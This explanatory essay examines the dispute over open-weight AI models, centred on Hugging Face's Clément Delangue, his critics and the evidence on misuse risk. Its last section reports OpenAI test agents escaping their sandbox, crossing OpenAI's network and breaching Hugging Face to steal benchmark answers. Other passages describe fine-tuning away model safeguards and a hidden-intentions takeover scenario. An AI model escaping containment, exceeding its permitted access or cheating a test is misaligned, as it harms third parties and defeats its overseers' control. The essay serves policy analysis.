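# Clément Delangue, his safety critics and the dispute over open AI weights

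## Delangue's case for open weights and who disputes it

Clément Delangue is the French co-founder and chief executive of Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models. Since at least 2023, he has argued before Congress and in the press that sharing models openly makes AI safer. His opponents answer that some models are too dangerous to release this way because nobody can take them back afterwards.

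### Weights, downloads and Hugging Face

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, billions of them in a large language model. Add a fairly short program to run them and you have the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. (Delangue often says "open source", which strictly asks for more.)

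The usual alternative is access through an application programming interface (API). Users send requests over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and return answers. The weights stay there, so the developer can log requests, block some of them, suspend accounts, or quickly replace the model with a corrected one.

The developer has none of these powers over a downloaded model. It runs on hardware that the user owns or rents, where the developer cannot see what it is used for. The user can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to read its own records, while someone else might do so to remove safeguards, such as the model's trained refusals to help with a crime.

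Hugging Face hosts model files, datasets and small applications. In June 2023 Delangue told Congress that users had shared over 200,000 open models, 5,000 of them in the previous week (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, hearing transcript, 2024). By September 2026 the site had more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia (*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026).

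### The argument, premise by premise

In a 2023 interview TIME put the safety objection to Delangue directly. Some people think it dangerous to spread advanced AI widely, and easier to keep a few big players on a short leash; what did he make of that? He replied that the biggest risk is "to have power and understanding concentrated in the hands of a few". Companies may mean well, he said, but they are profit-seeking by nature, and regulators can't regulate something they don't understand. Taken together with what he told Congress that June, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

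1. The largest risk from AI is that a few organisations, mostly companies seeking profit, end up with the power and the understanding.
2. Open release lets outsiders inspect models, so that researchers find faults and regulators learn what they are regulating.
3. Wide access creates "counterpowers": startups, universities, nonprofits and public bodies that can build with AI themselves and push back against the large companies.
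4. So openness lowers the total risk.

Delangue gave more evidence for premise 2 than for any other. In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023), he cited University of Maryland researchers who developed a watermark for AI text, a hidden statistical pattern that software can detect, by working on OPT, a language model that Meta had released openly. He also cited a Stanford study of how well AI developers complied with the draft EU AI Act. BigScience, an open project led by Hugging Face, was the only one to score above 75%, while several closed developers scored below 25%.

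These examples support Delangue's premise but do little to establish his conclusion. The Maryland work shows outsiders doing safety research that they could hardly have done through an API, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can also leave the watermark off. The Stanford scores measure compliance with a law that requires a good deal of disclosure. Open projects unsurprisingly disclose more, but a well-documented model can still be dangerous.

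Companies can also let outsiders inspect their models without publishing the weights. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI auditing who testified beside Delangue, asked Congress to support access to models for independent researchers. She cited an EU law that already created such access and a British announcement that Google DeepMind and OpenAI would open their models to the government. Neither requires anyone to publish weights. Chowdhury did not offer this as a rebuttal of Delangue, and access on a company's terms is less useful than having one's own copy. Still, if auditors can get access another way, premise 2 supports transparency in general more than it supports open weights.

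The cost of training complicates premise 3. Shahin Farshchi, whose firm Lux Capital had invested in Hugging Face, told the same hearing that the most advanced generative models cost more than $100 million to train. A university that downloads one therefore depends on a richer organisation having chosen to release it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who belongs to the movement worried about AI takeover, similarly argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, that open weights let people use a model but do not turn them into a leading lab. They do gain independence, because no supplier can cut them off or change the terms. Alexander, who does not campaign for open weights, thinks this could decide whether people enter the age of advanced AI as "free yeomen" or as "corporate serfs".

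Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on a comparison that Delangue did not make in 2023. He would have to weigh the risk that openness removes by spreading power and knowledge against its marginal risk, meaning whatever it adds to the dangers that search engines, other software and closed models already create. Concentrated power could be the biggest risk, and open release could still do more harm than good if it reduced that concentration only slightly and helped many criminals. Critics have to make the same comparison, because showing that open weights help some criminals does not show that total risk goes up.

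In his written testimony to Congress, Delangue acknowledged that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors". He proposed what he called ethical openness, a mixture of documentation, moderation, staged releases and gating (requiring users to identify themselves or get approval before they download). He told TIME that Hugging Face could enforce community standards to stop harmful models from spreading.

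### Matheny at the 2023 hearing

Delangue came closest to a face-to-face exchange with a safety critic at that hearing, on 22 June 2023. Jason Matheny, then president of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, wanted risk assessments before companies trained very large models, safety tests before they deployed them, and company reports on the largest training runs, those above 10^26 computing operations. These rules would have applied to closed developers too.

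Representative Brian Babin asked how to keep basic AI research open without endangering national security. Matheny answered that people were only beginning to learn how the largest models might help with cyber weapons, biological weapons and mass disinformation. He said the government should require some red teaming before anyone published or open-sourced such a model, because afterward "we're unable to take it back". In red teaming, experts attack a model to find out what it can be made to do.

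Babin had asked Matheny and another witness that question, and Matheny did not mention Delangue or Hugging Face. Delangue spoke a little later, unprompted, to add to "the previous points" about keeping open science safe. He replied that secrecy slows the United States more than it slows China.

Delangue may well be right about China, but that doesn't address Matheny's argument that models should be tested before release because release is irreversible. Under Matheny's approach, a model that passed could still be released to everyone. Delangue's own testimony endorsed staged releases, so the two men probably disagreed less than their exchange suggests.

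Delangue and Matheny differed more clearly on what a government should regulate. Delangue compared AI to software and wanted rules for particular uses in particular sectors. Matheny had just told the chairman that with large general-purpose models "we may not know enough in advance to specify the use cases", so he wanted tests of the model itself. The difference matters a lot for open weights, because a rule about uses constrains a hospital or bank that deploys a model but does little about an anonymous person who is already breaking the law with a downloaded copy.

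### The July 2026 letter

Three years later, open weights had far better-known supporters. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American closed models on several tests and cost far less to run. Parts of the US government responded by looking for ways to limit open releases, 吕 (2026) reported in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Hugging Face, replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

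Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first signatories. OpenAI signed later, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, and Google is now listed too. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic was not among them.

The letter is a coalition's text, so it shows what Hugging Face was willing to sign and not necessarily how Delangue would put the case himself. Still, the case has shifted since his 2023 statements. Concentration remains a concern, but in 2023 Delangue described the danger as "big private companies" and was offering civil society a counterweight to them. The 2026 letter, which Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta also signed, describes the danger as "a small number of closed models".

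Security has become the most prominent argument for open weights. The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. They add that relying on a few closed systems creates single points of failure. After Hugging Face itself was breached in July 2026, the security argument was no longer only theoretical.

They also concede more than Delangue did in his testimony, writing that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. This is close to Matheny's premise. They conclude from it that governments should not prohibit open weights, and they ask for evaluation, red teaming and protections tied to demonstrated harms. They do not mention the staged releases and gating that Delangue had offered Congress.

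A ban is easy to argue against, however, and Matheny had never proposed one. The signatories differ from critics like him on timing. He wanted testing to be a condition of release, whereas protections that wait for a demonstrated harm come after the weights are out.

### Who is on the other side

Alexander tried to find out who was leading the opposition to the letter and reported that "nobody's admitted to it". Supporters of open weights tend to suspect AI safety advocates. Alexander considers this a reasonable guess, because anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so no developer can keep it permanently aligned. But he found that most safety organisations have stayed "quietly neutral". A few have proposed policies that would incidentally rule out open weights, and they treat this as collateral damage. This is one well-connected observer's impression, and Alexander says he isn't fully up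 to date on the field and asks readers for counterexamples.

His own neutrality is tactical. He expects open weights to be unsustainable in the long run. He also thinks the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, which would give people some time to prepare for what open models will soon be able to do. And he predicts that governments will restrict them after the first serious AI-assisted crime regardless of what anyone says now, so campaigning for a ban would use up goodwill that safety advocates need for other causes. Anyone who doubts that the first disaster will be small should find this much less reassuring than he does.

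Anthropic's position is the least clear. Alexander reports that the company issued a statement supporting "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities", and he calls the statement ambiguous. He writes that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If they do, Anthropic's condition would exclude the strongest ones, and as far as Alexander could tell, the company did not say what should happen then.

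Within the US government, concern about open weights centers largely on China. Alexander describes officials who lean against open weights for that reason but have not asked for a full ban.

Hardly any of this is criticism of Delangue. Matheny was talking about the largest models, whoever released them. Alexander mentions Hugging Face as a signatory and as the victim of a security incident, but his doubts concern open weights in general. The US Justice Department has questions about Hugging Face in particular, but they are about competition and arise from the company's sale.

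### Who gains

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Shareholders would get about $11.9 billion, and up to $1 billion would be used to retain staff, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The sale had not closed by 4 December. It still needs regulatory approval, and the companies expect to complete it in the first half of 2027.

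Huang writes that Delangue came to him with the idea. As a co-founder, Delangue presumably owns a good part of the company Nvidia is buying, and a law against open weights would have wrecked its value. Nvidia has its own reason to like open models. Shepard (2026) observed in Fortune that they could spread the use of AI around the world and so help Nvidia sell more chips.

Delangue's financial interest doesn't refute his argument. Whether open release lowers the total risk depends on facts about models, criminals and companies, and those facts would be the same if he owned nothing. But his interest does affect how far readers should take his word. They don't need to trust him about the Maryland research, because they can look it up. He gave no evidence that readers could check for ranking concentrated power as the biggest risk, so it is fair to remember, when judging that claim, that he sells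 the remedy he proposes.

Delangue accuses the closed labs of marketing through fear, and they do have a commercial motive to do so. By July 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had confidentially filed for stock-market listings at valuations near $1 trillion. 吕 points out that those valuations rested on selling access to closed models at high prices, which good free models would undercut. Matheny told Congress in 2023 that many AI firms wanted government oversight partly because it was "good for their business".

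Whether open-weight models can help people break into computer systems doesn't depend on whether Anthropic profits from saying so. A commercial motive is a reason to want evidence from people who don't sell API access, but it is a poor predictor of the position a company takes. OpenAI had about as much to lose as Anthropic and signed the letter anyway. Microsoft, which 吕 describes as OpenAI's largest shareholder, organised it.

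The sale does bear on premise 1 of the argument. Justice Department officials are asking whether it would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report relayed in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). If most open models reach the public through one website, its owner has some of the concentrated power that Delangue warned about, though less than a closed lab has, because people keep the models they have already downloaded. Huang has promised that the site will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. In 2023, Delangue's view of such assurances was that companies might have good intentions but remain profit-seeking by nature.

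## Whether a release can be undone and its safeguards can last

When Matheny warned Congress in 2023 that nobody could take back a released model, he gave the first step of an argument that critics of open weights still rely on. In full it goes something like this:

1. Once people have copied a model, its developer cannot recall it, patch their copies or watch what they do with it.
2. Users can remove its safeguards at low cost.
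3. Some models could do severe harm without safeguards.
4. So whoever releases such a model creates a risk that no later decision can remove.

Anthropic endorsed much of this in its July 2026 statement on open weights. It argued that guardrails are very hard to apply to open-weight models, that the models' use is very hard to monitor, and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. The company wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and would use the results to judge whether open models are riskier. It does not ask for a ban, but it also doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails.

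Even if every premise is true, the conclusion doesn't show that release is a mistake, because permanence also protects the benefits. A hospital that builds its record-keeping on a downloaded model won't lose the model if a supplier goes out of business. But a developer that misjudges a dangerous model and releases it can't reverse the decision.

### What a developer can do afterwards

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later in 2025. People were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If testers had found the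 same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it couldn't have made anyone switch.

The difference is larger for deliberate misuse, because a criminal is very unlikely to install the correction. A company that catches someone planning an attack through its API can close the account and look for similar ones, but the developer of a downloaded model will usually not find out unless the police or a journalist tells it.

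Recall can be partial, though. Casper and colleagues grant that a model becomes much less accessible when companies stop serving it. This may matter more as open models get larger. Moonshot says Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), according to TechInformed. That is far too large for a home computer, so most people will use it through a hosting company, which can drop it. But a criminal group with some money can still rent hardware and run its own copy.

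Supporters of open weights can also answer that a released model soon stops mattering, because defenders will have better ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far ahead the closed models are. In one of its tests, The Last Ones, a model must chain many steps into a complete attack on a simulated network. The open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026). DeepSeek's open V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest closed models at hacking.

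This objection has some force for hacking. Once defenders have used a newer model to find and fix a flaw, an older model can't exploit it against anyone who has installed the fix. The objection has less force for biology, because a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen would be about as useful to that novice five years later, unless vaccines or controls on materials had improved. Anthropic worries that capable models might turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defences would take years even in the best case.

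Further training can also make a released model more capable. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro, from October 2026, as K3 with much more training. K3.1 Pro solved more than 80% of the tasks on Moonshot's own hacking test, up from about a third for K3. The extra training took a laboratory's resources, so few criminals could repeat it, but other well-funded groups could try because K3's weights are public.

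A different objection is that closed weights can leak. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, quotes the list of thieves that Anthropic planned to guard against. The list included criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, as well as state hacking programmes, but only those that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excluded sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. Competitors can also use distillation, training their own model on a closed model's answers, to copy much of its ability without stealing anything. Anthropic says that this can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of American ones.

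Keeping weights closed therefore doesn't guarantee that others won't get them. Still, a government that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, whereas an open release gives it to everyone, including small groups that could never have stolen it. If a thief did post the weights online, the closed developer, like an open one, could not recall them. This risk is a strong reason for closed labs to improve their security, but only a weak reason to publish weights.

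### How easily safeguards come off

Some safeguards sit outside the model, such as a filter that checks its answers for dangerous content. A person who runs the model at home can leave the filter out. Refusals are harder to avoid because training builds them into the weights, but further training can remove them.

Researchers measure how well safeguards resist removal by counting the fine-tuning steps they withstand. Each step slightly adjusts the model's weights using a batch of examples. Casper and colleagues report that the usual safety training fails within dozens of steps. Inventors of tamper-resistant methods often claim that their methods withstand thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack them, the best last several hundred steps. Such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Owners can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune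 it on harmless material.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count hundreds of versions of gpt-oss that users have altered to remove its refusals, and thousands of such "uncensored" copies of advanced open models across Hugging Face.

OpenAI had planned for users removing gpt-oss's safeguards. It delayed the release for extra testing, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that even then it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. This seems the right kind of test, since a developer that expects its safeguards to be removed needs to know what the model can do without them. But Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI worked without outside oversight and used a baseline that changes as new models are released. A series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could all pass. Casper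 and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

Some models may have safeguards so weak that an attacker has little to remove. In a joint assessment in July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities shortly before Moonshot published the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). TechInformed reports that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks.

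Supporters of open weights accept a good deal of this. *Open Technical Problems* has 22 authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, two of the best-known researchers warning of catastrophic risks from AI, and Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face. The paper says that open weights spread irreversibly, and that users can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. It also credits open weights with real benefits to safety, such as independent research on DeepSeek's R1 model. Ghosh doesn't speak for Delangue, but Hugging Face itself signed the July letter, which concedes that developers lose control of released weights. The two sides still disagree about how much developers can do before release to make tampering harder, and whether APIs are any better.

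### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker access to what the model learned in training. If the training data left out dangerous material, the attacker has to train the model on it, which should be much harder. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea for biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Most of them worked at AISI or EleutherAI, a group that builds open models.

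They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the most heavily filtered model, they discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect biology words. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set, many of them harmless. In a gentler version, they used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

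The researchers then tested the models on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. On the stricter form of the test, which did not show the answer choices side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

To test whether the effect of filtering would last, the team fine-tuned the filtered models on papers about the missing topics. The models still substantially resisted learning the material after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous topics.

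This is the best evidence that a safeguard can outlast release, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge its limits. Their attack ran for only ten thousand steps, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run many more. They think finding suitable text to train on may be the bigger obstacle, because the dataset and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody has yet shown how much of an obstacle that is.

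The filtered models also answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A model that can search the web might therefore look up what its developer left out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a passage can read it without the model's help. That is less reassuring when the person is a novice who needs the passage explained. Circuit breaking helped against this weakness, but none of the defences tested worked when the researchers combined the passages with fine-tuning.

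It is also unclear how far the result carries over to larger models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models tested, which had no chatbot training and answered only multiple-choice questions. Casper and colleagues mention another study in which a form of filtering did not work on gpt-oss. They also doubt whether filtering could separate abilities as closely linked as attacking software and defending it.

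### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot provided some evidence on that point when it released K3.1 Pro. The company had noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as its training grew. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept ordinary programming tasks.

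Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the software run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
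| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of what the uncut version had gained over K3. The effect was much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*. One likely reason is that a model that can read code well enough to repair it can also find ways to break it. Another is that O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start, while Moonshot built on K3 and could not remove what it had already learned. Comparing the two versions also doesn't show how quickly a user could restore the lost points by fine-tuning.

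Moonshot's stated aim was the narrower one of not extending what freely available models could do, and by its own figures it succeeded. The released model does slightly worse on these tasks than DeepSeek's, which the uncut version would have beaten. But anyone looking for help with an attack can still download either model, and Moonshot's solves four-fifths of the tasks.

### Delangue's reply about APIs

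Delangue replies that closed models offer less control than critics claim. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. Delangue (2026) responded on X that APIs and limited releases "are not a safety policy, they're a business model". He didn't object to the business model as long as companies were transparent about it, but he thought such restrictions give "a false impression of control and safety", especially in cybersecurity.

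The Mythos incident partly supports Delangue. Anthropic tried to limit who could use one of its strongest models, and people got in anyway. Such restrictions could do harm if they persuade everyone else that there is time to prepare. But Anthropic can shut out an intruder it discovers, while no developer can cut off someone who has downloaded a model's weights. Restrictions may also reduce misuse even if they earn the developer money.

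Either side could cite the report on misuse of Claude that Anthropic (2026) published in September. Suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, commercial spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions were among those who misused Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Only one case, of illicit distillation, involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos class. So Delangue is right that serious attackers use closed models. Yet Anthropic could see this misuse and warn others, though nobody knows how much more it missed. Nobody could compile a similar report on people running K3 on their own machines.

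An API is an imperfect safety measure, and it becomes less effective as open models improve, because an attacker who loses a Claude account can switch to an open model such as K3.1 Pro. This weakens the case for relying on APIs, but it is hardly an argument for more open release, which causes the problem.

### Whether to wait for the first disaster

Alexander accepts that released models are beyond control, but he doesn't think this settles what to do now. He is reluctant to use up goodwill on a ban because of a broader argument he makes in Astral Codex Ten. He argues that societies hate to prepare for disasters and overreact once one has happened, so people should press for early action only against dangers where waiting for the first serious harm would be too late. He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI is such a danger, because a clever enough system would hide its intentions until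 it could win. He doesn't put hacking in this category, because although criminals might do billions of dollars of damage with open models, governments would then step in, long before the internet collapsed.

He finds bioterrorism scarier but expects it to follow the same course. Most bioterrorists are ineffective, and the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. He expects AI to make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An anthrax mailing might then kill two people instead of one, and he thinks governments would panic and ban everything.

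A ban, however, could only stop the next release, not remove the models already in circulation. Alexander's argument therefore depends on the danger growing gradually enough that the models available at the time of the first attack are still fairly weak. Moonshot's hacking scores give some reason to doubt this. The best-known open model of July solved a third of the tasks, and its successor solved 81% three months later. Biological ability may well grow more slowly than hacking ability.

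Alexander raises a version of this problem and calls it the strongest counterargument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no attempted attack in the short interval between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement, in which case the first warning would be a catastrophe. He thinks it more likely that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, so that a small one comes first, and that hacking alone will alarm governments enough to act. Both replies depend on an alarmed government being able to stop the next release, but Alexander himself says the best open models come from China.

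## How much risk open weights add: bioweapons and cyberattacks

Nobody can undo an open release, but how much that matters depends on the marginal risk, meaning the harm the release adds beyond what would have happened anyway. In early 2024, 25 researchers proposed a procedure for estimating that risk.

### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, dealt with deliberate misuse. The group included Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face and Rumman Chowdhury, who had testified beside Delangue. Their framework has six steps:

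1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then checked seven published analyses of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't by itself establish that open models have made society less safe.

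The framework can't be used to decide whether to release a model, because it includes no method for weighing the risks against the benefits. It also covers only risks people have already thought of, and the paper excludes scenarios in which AI takes over.

Hugging Face used the same reasoning that year, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for comments on open weights. The company cited the framework and told the agency to compare the risks of open models with those of systems without AI. It argued that states don't need open weights, since they would probably rather build their own models. It also said an open model could be riskier than an API only if the attacker needs fine-tuning that the API doesn't offer, the malicious content is easy to recognise automatically, and the API's safeguards withstand simple tricks.

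This test is useful, and it doesn't always favour open weights. Code that breaks into a computer often looks like code a security engineer would write, so an API's filters may add little protection against hacking. A request for help growing a dangerous virus is probably easier to recognise. So by Hugging Face's own conditions, open release could add more risk in biology than in hacking, though the company hardly discussed biology in its comments.

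### The Llama 2 claim

The best-known early claim about open weights and bioweapons came from Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns for regulation of social media and AI. In September 2023 he spoke at a closed Senate forum on AI, for which Delangue wrote a statement. According to Press Herald, Harris said that his team had needed only $800 and a few hours to strip the safety controls from Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, and that the altered model had then given instructions for making a biological weapon. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, replied that anyone could find that information on the internet.

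The report of Zuckerberg's reply comes from two anonymous people who knew what had happened in the meeting, and Meta declined to comment. Harris's first claim is easy to believe, because other researchers have removed safeguards just as cheaply. His second is harder to assess, because a model can produce a recipe that sounds right but doesn't work, and the press accounts mention no outside expert who checked this one.

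If the recipe was accurate, Harris had completed half of the first step: he had named a threat (anthrax, in another account of the meeting), but apparently not who would carry it out or what equipment they would have. Zuckerberg's reply belongs to the second step, since it concerns what a would-be attacker could find without Llama. Neither man seems to have discussed existing defences, such as legal controls on dangerous pathogens, or new ones that might help.

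The fourth step needs an experiment in which some novices get the altered Llama 2, others get only a search engine, and experts judge what each group produces. Neither Harris nor Zuckerberg had run one. Zuckerberg's reply assumed that a chatbot adds nothing to documents already online. That may have been true of Llama 2, but it becomes less plausible as models get better at answering follow-up questions and spotting why a procedure failed.

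### Tests of help with biology

Research at the time had the same gap. In 2023 Gopal and colleagues asked volunteers to pose as people trying to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, using both the ordinary Llama 2 and a copy with its refusals removed. The ordinary model mostly refused, while the altered one gave some volunteers nearly all the key information. The study had no group using only the internet, so it showed the effect of removing refusals but not whether the model helped more than the internet alone would have. Kapoor and colleagues found that the study lacked both an estimate of existing risk and evidence of marginal risk.

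They also pointed to two studies from early 2024 that compared language models with the internet, one of them from RAND, which Matheny then led. Neither found that the models significantly increased access to the information needed for a biological attack. Kapoor and colleagues added that information may not be the main obstacle.

Laboratory skill may be a bigger obstacle, and Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices with it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. From June to August 2025, the novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five without it (6.6%).

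The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though chance could explain the difference. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 did not give novices the skills of virologists, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of their success on a typical task, and open models have improved a great deal since.

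In August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make its open model gpt-oss. It trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking puzzles. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly raise the level of biological ability available from open models.

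Comparing gpt-oss with other open models is more informative than comparing it with o3. The public can use o3 only through OpenAI, with refusals and monitoring, whereas anyone can run gpt-oss without them. An open model weaker than o3 could therefore still give an attacker something new.

This evidence supports the critics' case less strongly than Harris suggested in 2023, but it doesn't show that the open models of December 2026 are safe. Showing that would take a trial with current models and many more novices.

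### Attackers with open models

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in one part of hacking, the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for it, such as fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of odd input until something breaks. The researchers knew of no criminals who had successfully used an open model for this. They assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools than attackers.

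Two years later, open models can do much more than search for flaws. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro solved four-fifths of the company's exploit tasks. In September 2026 Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, and found that it produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. That rate would be low for a professional, but a program can keep trying, on hardware where no developer can stop it. However, these flaws were already known, so the exploits should fail against anyone who has updated their browser.

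In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Criminals combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. They used known methods, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently. The agency thought good security practice would stop nearly all of the attacks.

Both sides can use this finding. If criminals switch between open models and resold accounts, then withholding the next open model would inconvenience them without stopping them. But resold accounts cost money and a company can close them, so open models presumably add some attacks that wouldn't otherwise have happened, though nobody has published an estimate of how many. "Good security practice" is also a demanding condition, because the people who get hacked are the ones who don't follow it.

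### The July 2026 breach

Hugging Face's strongest evidence for open weights comes from an attack on the company. *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) presents an account by the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who dates the attack to 9–13 July. When the company disclosed it on 16 July, it knew that AI agents (models that carry out long series of actions by themselves) had carried out the attack, but not whose agents they were.

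OpenAI gave the answer five days later. It had been running its own models on ExploitGym, a test of how well they can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI (2026) identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Both refused less than usual, and the company had left off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most they could do. In a later technical report, OpenAI traced the incident mainly to the unreleased model, a research prototype.

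The models had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to break out. They then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers to the test and went looking for them.

The agents got in through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face processes the datasets that users upload, and this one exploited two weaknesses to run its own code on a company machine, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents then collected passwords and keys and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal datasets, and OpenAI says they took test solutions from the production database. Hugging Face found no sign that they had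 altered the public models or datasets.

A language model that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts helped the staff notice a pattern that exposed the attack. The staff then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what the agents had done, and they first gave this work to leading commercial models through APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

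So the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines, and no attack data or passwords had to leave its systems. Within hours instead of days, the company had a timeline of the attack, a map of the stolen credentials, and a way to separate real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face concluded from this that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack begins. It added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the SANS Internet Storm Center, which is outside both companies, similarly advises against assuming that investigation tools will work on real attack material.

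The breach also complicates the case for keeping weights closed. These weights had never left OpenAI, yet the models still got out of what the company described as a highly isolated environment. But OpenAI could then shut the prototype down, encrypt it and restrict researchers' access to it. Developers give up that option when they release weights openly.

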